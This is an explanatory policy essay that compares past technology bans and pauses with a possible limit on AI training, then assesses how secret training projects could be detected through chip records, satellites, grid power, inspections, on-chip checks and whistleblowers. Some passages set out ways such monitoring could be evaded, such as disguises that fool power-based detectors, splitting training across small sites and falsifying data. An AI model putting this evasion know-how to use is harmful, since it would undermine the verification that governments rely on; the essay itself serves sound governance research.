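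No one else is known to have produced a gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's experiments, but several companies want to. Two that launched in 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed, citing money problems and internal conflict. One of Manhattan's founders then started Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Another company, Preventive, has looked for places to work outside the United States, including the United Arab Emirates, according to *Build-A-Baby* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics). Moving the work abroad to avoid US restrictions would be displacement, but Preventive has not announced a pregnancy.

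Biological obstacles have helped the prohibitions on embryo editing hold. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before starting a pregnancy, so it cannot tell whether the whole embryo is healthy (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

There is also little medical demand for germline editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos made and choose a healthy one. Editing would help the few whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. One biotech founder told a conference in 2025 that germline editing was useful only for enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent. Many more parents might pay for that, but scientists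 doubt that editing would work for a trait as complex as intelligence.

The ban has held for eight years, but during that time the banned product was unreliable and few people needed it. That may not last. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported new laboratory editing of human embryos at the single-cell stage. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko told Undark that a well-funded company could probably solve the testing problem for specific diseases within a few years. Preventive's founder has estimated that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars.

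Some of the restraint comes from private organizations. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise gene-editing methods, forbids licensees to use them on the human germline. Three industry and scientific bodies for cell and gene therapy have called for a ten-year global ban (Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). Their members treat patients with gene editing that is not inherited, and a scandal over gene-edited babies could damage that business. AI has no comparable group of large companies that would profit from a ban on the most advanced models.

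### Pauses that ended and pauses that didn't

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread a disease or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers around the world complied, as far as anyone knows. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the risks came to look smaller than scientists had feared.

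The pause lasted about seven months and had a definite next step. The field was small, much of its money came from public agencies, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. Competition soon put more strain on the rules. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used biological material the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

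Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that enforcing a long AI pause could lead to tyranny, divides moratoria into two kinds in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Some end quickly, like the recombinant DNA pause and the 2014 American moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Others turn into indefinite bans, like those on human cloning and germline editing. In 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for a planned three months, but the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

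Barnett also puts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in the second group, because a treaty banning tests above ground followed in 1963. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, so the moratorium collapsed before governments made it permanent.

He thinks an AI pause would probably become indefinite if developers had to prove their systems safe before it ended. An indefinite pause would be much harder to enforce than a short one. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost half during a seven-month pause, but by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years.

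### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Between late 2008 and September 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met American pollution limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road. Regulators had approved the models because they passed those tests. The fraud covered about 11 million cars worldwide.

Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. In 2014 the researchers reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted cheating on emissions tests after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

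Volkswagen's emissions scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, or about €2,700 a car, and courts have sent several people to prison. If cheating saved an illustrative €300 a car, a company that thought its chance of getting caught was below 10% would expect to come out ahead on average. Volkswagen may well have thought the chance was that low, because it had passed the official test for years.

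The total cost was about 14% of Volkswagen's revenue in 2015, while the EU's AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose models, such as frontier developers, to 3% of yearly turnover. Like Volkswagen, an AI developer could also face lawsuits. But raising the fine would deter less than a test the company could not predict, and AI developers still run many of their safety tests themselves. Researchers could test a Volkswagen without asking the company, by renting or buying one. They can test a released AI model in much the same way, but not one that a developer keeps for internal use.

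### What 224 studies of treaties found

Single cases cannot show how often international rules work. The broadest attempt to measure this is a 2022 review in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier and Hoffman, who co-wrote it, summarise it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to his account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers, of which 82 were good enough to combine statistically.

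The team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, to compare effects on things as different as child labour and pollution. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the prestige and then faced no consequences.

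Among the features negotiators can choose for treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better, which slightly favours an agreement between the United States and China over one among the G20.

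These results are evidence against an AI treaty based on reporting alone. They are weaker evidence against the American state laws, which also rely heavily on transparency, because a state can sue a company far more easily than anyone can punish a government. The review is also a limited guide to any single treaty. It analysed 53 treaties (Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*) out of more than 250,000. A z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so it is a better measure of whether a treaty had an effect than of how large that effect was. Governments may also add sanctions mainly to treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the sanctions explain less of those treaties' success.

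### Technologies that people declined to pursue

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, reviews three cases in which people passed up a valuable technology because of concerns about other people or ethics. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Many countries have limited or banned nuclear power. Companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test the first Covid-19 vaccines, although such trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier.

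The sums are large, but it is hard to say who had an incentive to pursue them. A vaccine company would not have earned most of the value of the lives it saved, and no oil company could have charged the world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. An AI developer expects to be paid for what it builds, so it would lose more by holding back.

A restriction can slow the fall in costs that would otherwise make it obsolete. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them. Starting around 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and cut the number of new plants, so engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Whether this would happen with AI depends on how much developers learn from selling and using their models, and AI Impacts is very unsure how much they do. A rule that allowed unlimited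 private research would probably have much less effect on costs.

### How examples mislead

Both sides can easily find examples, because the record of restricted technologies is biased in two directions. A technology abandoned early leaves no product behind, so anyone who starts from the technologies that exist today will mostly notice the restrictions that failed. But people also overlook failed rules, because governments repeal them or stop enforcing them, and successful cheats keep quiet. Without regular air measurements, for example, compliance with the Montreal Protocol on CFC-11 would still appear perfect.

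For the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts' researchers brainstorm, ask around and search for possible cases of restraint, then investigate the promising ones. They have also listed about a dozen candidates they have not investigated, from airships to genetic engineering of humans. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how common restraint is, because the researchers set out to collect successes. Looking only at the technologies around us can create the opposite bias. If half of 100 restrictions worked, a writer who did this might notice 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes, and conclude that restrictions work 20% of the time.

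### Which cases resemble AI

| Case | Profit from cheating | Who could do it | Visibility | Legal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Modest | Many chemical plants | High in the air, but with a delay of years | Other foaming gases |
| Gene-edited babies | Small so far | Skilled fertility laboratories | Low unless somebody talks | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mainly scientific credit | A small research field | High once scientists published | Other experiments |
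| Volkswagen | Large | Big carmakers | Low in the official test, high on the road | Cleaner but costlier cars |
| Largest AI training runs | Potentially enormous | About five companies | Data centres are visible, their work much less so | Existing or specialised models |

Volkswagen is the closest match for the leading AI developers. It was a large, well-known company with much to lose, and regulators had authority over it, yet it cheated on emissions rules for nearly seven years because its cars could pass the test. Having few companies to watch helps a regulator only if it can check what they actually do.

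The illegal CFC-11 producers are more like the AI developers who follow the leaders. There were more of them, they were less well known, and outsiders depended on one government, China's, to act against them. It did act, but the producers were a small part of China's economy and were embarrassing the country abroad. The government would have much less reason to act against Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models are among China's best.

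AI today has little in common with recombinant DNA research in 1974, when a few scientists could stop most of the field by writing a letter. The petition that over 1,200 AI workers signed in July 2026 is the nearest equivalent, but their employers own the computers and have investors to repay. Germline editing is a better comparison for a capability that is still unreliable and few customers want. Governments banned it before an industry existed. It is too late to do that for large AI models, but it may still be possible for superintelligence.

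AI differs from all four cases in the alternatives available. Foam makers could buy another gas and keep selling foam, and most couples can screen their embryos instead. A developer under a training limit could keep selling its current models and build specialised ones for medicine or driving, but these would earn less than it hopes to make from a system that can do most human work.

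## Whether a secret AI project could be detected

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests for years because the company could predict how regulators would test them. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would have a similar problem if they visited only the data centres that governments and companies had declared. They would have to establish where the world's AI chips are, what the owners use them for, and whether anyone has undeclared chips.

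*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding undeclared chips is the hardest of these tasks. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, and if they can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can cut its power. They don't know where to look for a hidden data centre, and the smaller it is, the more it resembles an ordinary building. The paper compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of checking them. Seven would put inspectors in known sites, but two include no method of finding hidden ones.

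### Records from chip makers

Sales and production records can show who bought each chip. They are unusually useful for AI because few companies make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that many steps in making an AI chip have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

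A registry would give every chip an identity number and record each change of owner until somebody scrapped it. In a taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, so governments could also halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

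Records are much weaker for chips that companies have already sold. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

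### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The main clue is cooling, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s may occupy only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

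These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure is based on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether 10,000 chips is a good enough detection limit depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals name a maximum for a single training run. At 40% of an H100's top speed, and about a kilowatt per chip, they compare as follows:

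| Limit on a training run | Who uses it | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | Visible by satellite, if not concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Two proposals | 79,000 | 79 MW | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP | American state laws, as a threshold for duties | 7,900 | 8 MW | Borderline |
| 10^25 FLOP | One proposal | 790 | 0.8 MW | Probably not |
| 10^24 FLOP | The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 79 | 0.08 MW | No |

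Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit, but enforcing a low one would depend almost entirely on other evidence. Satellite images also can't show who is using a data centre. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI combines these images with building permits to estimate a site's power and computing capacity, but acknowledges that AI companies sometimes rent computing under secret deals.

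Electricity data may reveal much smaller sites, at least in a country whose government cooperates. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That practically rules out private homes. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much on average, but hardly any use it as steadily, day and night, as AI chips would. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to locate illegal cannabis farms, and cut electricity theft by over 80%.

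Some sites would not stand out in the meter data, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings at random. If a project has k sites and inspectors visit a share f of all candidate buildings, they miss every site with probability (1 − f)^k. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need about 131 sites of 16 chips, assuming low-precision arithmetic that doubles each chip's speed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one site, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the roughly 235,000 candidate buildings over the two years, or about 2,650 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to visit about 24,000 buildings a year. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

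This is encouraging for a government looking for illegal projects on its own territory. But Parshall assumes that the meters are trustworthy, that inspectors recognise a hidden site when they visit it, and that nobody generates power off the grid. The first assumption fails if the government supplying the data is also running the project.

### Inspectors on site

On-site inspection is the best-tested way to check a known data centre, and governments could begin it now. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and compare a company's records with its equipment. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. The main limit is labour, since a small inspectorate can't cover every site at the same time.

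Proposals from Uppsala University's April 2026 research event aim to rely less on inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. International bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The researchers would therefore begin with continuous data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong, when a member asked, or for routine visits to the largest sites.

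An inspectorate could find it difficult to recruit, because inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It would also have to revise its methods constantly, because AI is changing far faster than chemical weapons have.

### Devices that report what chips are doing

A power meter outside the operator's control may reveal whether a data centre is training a model or just running one. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm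 rate of 1%. Against the most effective of eight disguises, it detected at least 87% over a day, and that disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93–267%. The paper had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

More intrusive devices could show exactly which model a company trained and on what data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would record traffic between chips, and security features inside the chips that would log their computations. Inspectors could add taps to some existing hardware, but logging may require new chips. Both need substantial research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat.

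Chips that securely count their own operations are also years away. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering by the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began today, both steps would be finished between 2032 and 2034. By then, companies other than today's few suppliers may be making advanced chips, in which case governments would have lost their easiest way to require such counters.

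Location checks are much closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Beijing. According to Ansari, a worldwide system might need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

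The Chip Security Act, part of the American defence bill awaiting a House vote, could make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The version a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism, but let it choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners will have time to prepare unless audits are random or come at very short notice.

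The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026). Nvidia, a member of the association, did not confirm his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, warns that hackers might exploit the tracking system.

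A location check shows where a chip is, but not what it is doing. It also covers only chips that can respond to the check, so it would do little to find chips that are already missing.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies and whistleblowers can reveal a project too small for satellites to see and explain what it is for. Governments already have intelligence agencies and could set up whistleblower programmes quickly. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that intelligence gathering from human sources could be ready in less than a year.

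*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. In May, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026).

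The main uncertainty is whether anyone will talk. If 100 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But the same formula fails for the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 50,000 employees. A yearly chance of 0.01% each would have made exposure in the first year 99% likely, yet the first important defector came after sixteen years. Many employees probably didn't know enough to expose the programme, and those who knew enough faced the same danger if they spoke.

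### Three layers and one deception

Several mediocre detection methods can together be as useful as one very good one. Suppose, as an invented example, that chip records, satellite images and informants each have a 40% chance of exposing a particular secret site in a year, and that they fail independently. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 78%.

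Now suppose that the people running the site have a deception that, if it works, defeats all three methods. Adding more years of monitoring then doesn't help. If the deception has a 50% chance of working, the overall chance of detection can never exceed 50%:

| Chance of finding the site within | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 12% | 40% | 78% |
| Three independent methods | 32% | 78% | 99% |
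| Three methods, with a 50% chance that one deception defeats them all | 16% | 39% | 49% |

In the first year, three methods that share this weakness do slightly worse than one method without it. An inspectorate should therefore choose evidence from sources that no single government controls. A state could falsify both its own electricity data and its chip declarations, but it would find it harder to also change a Taiwanese factory's records and a rival's satellite images. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort and also support a shared inspectorate.

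According to the three-month column, even three independent methods would probably miss a site during a training run of that length. In practice, inspectors would have longer, because the developer must first acquire and install the chips, and a large site takes time to build. They would have much less time if the developer already had a suitable site.

### What could make detection harder

More efficient training would let a project shrink until satellites could no longer identify it. At today's efficiency, a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year needs 79,000 H100s. If efficiency triples annually, then in a little under two years 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model. Chips' performance per watt also improves by about 1.6 times a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. If both trends continue, the project would fall below 10 MW in about 16 months, provided it could get the newest chips.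 An agreement that tracked new chips could at least slow the second trend.

General-purpose hardware is a larger unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. If people could train dangerous models on those, there would be far more machines to track. Spreading training over many small sites causes a similar problem. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that existing technical measures leave a gap, but that combining chip registries with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence could close it.

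Research is harder to find than large training runs. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount Scher considers "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. A research ban might work mainly by discouraging people from trying. Scher guesses that it would reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

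The chips that are already missing may be the most immediate problem. If a million of them are comparable to H100s, inspectors could find 97% and still leave the 30,000 needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP. The remaining chips would be dangerous only if one project could gather most of them, which would also make them easier to find. Governments would have the best chance of finding them before an agreement took effect, while sellers still had records and owners had less reason to hide the chips.

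### Acting on what inspectors find

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only detection, but a government would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to act on. Suppose that 500 large data centres each have a power meter like the one that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, and that one of them is secretly training a model. On a given day, its meter has an 87% chance of raising an alarm, while the other 499 together produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. About 36% of alarms would be false. Repeating the test would not always help, because innocent equipment that set off an alarm one day might do so again the next.

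Inspectors would therefore need to visit the site, and somebody would have to demand the inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to a short-notice challenge inspection, according to Scher. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states avoid accusing a violator protected by a great power. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help against a small country with a powerful ally, but the United States or China could still refuse to let inspectors in.

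Baker and colleagues suggest making the refusal of an inspection a violation in itself, so that other members could respond without first proving what was inside the site. The members would still need to agree on a response in advance. Cutting off chip supplies would do little against a project that already had enough chips, and attacking a data centre could start a war. If the evidence came from a spy, publishing it might endanger them.

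Even a correct detection could be useless if the response is too slow. After the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia kept selling it chips for at least five months. An equally slow response to a secret training run would give the developer enough time to finish it. Once the developer had copied the weights to other sites, closing the data centre would no longer remove the model.
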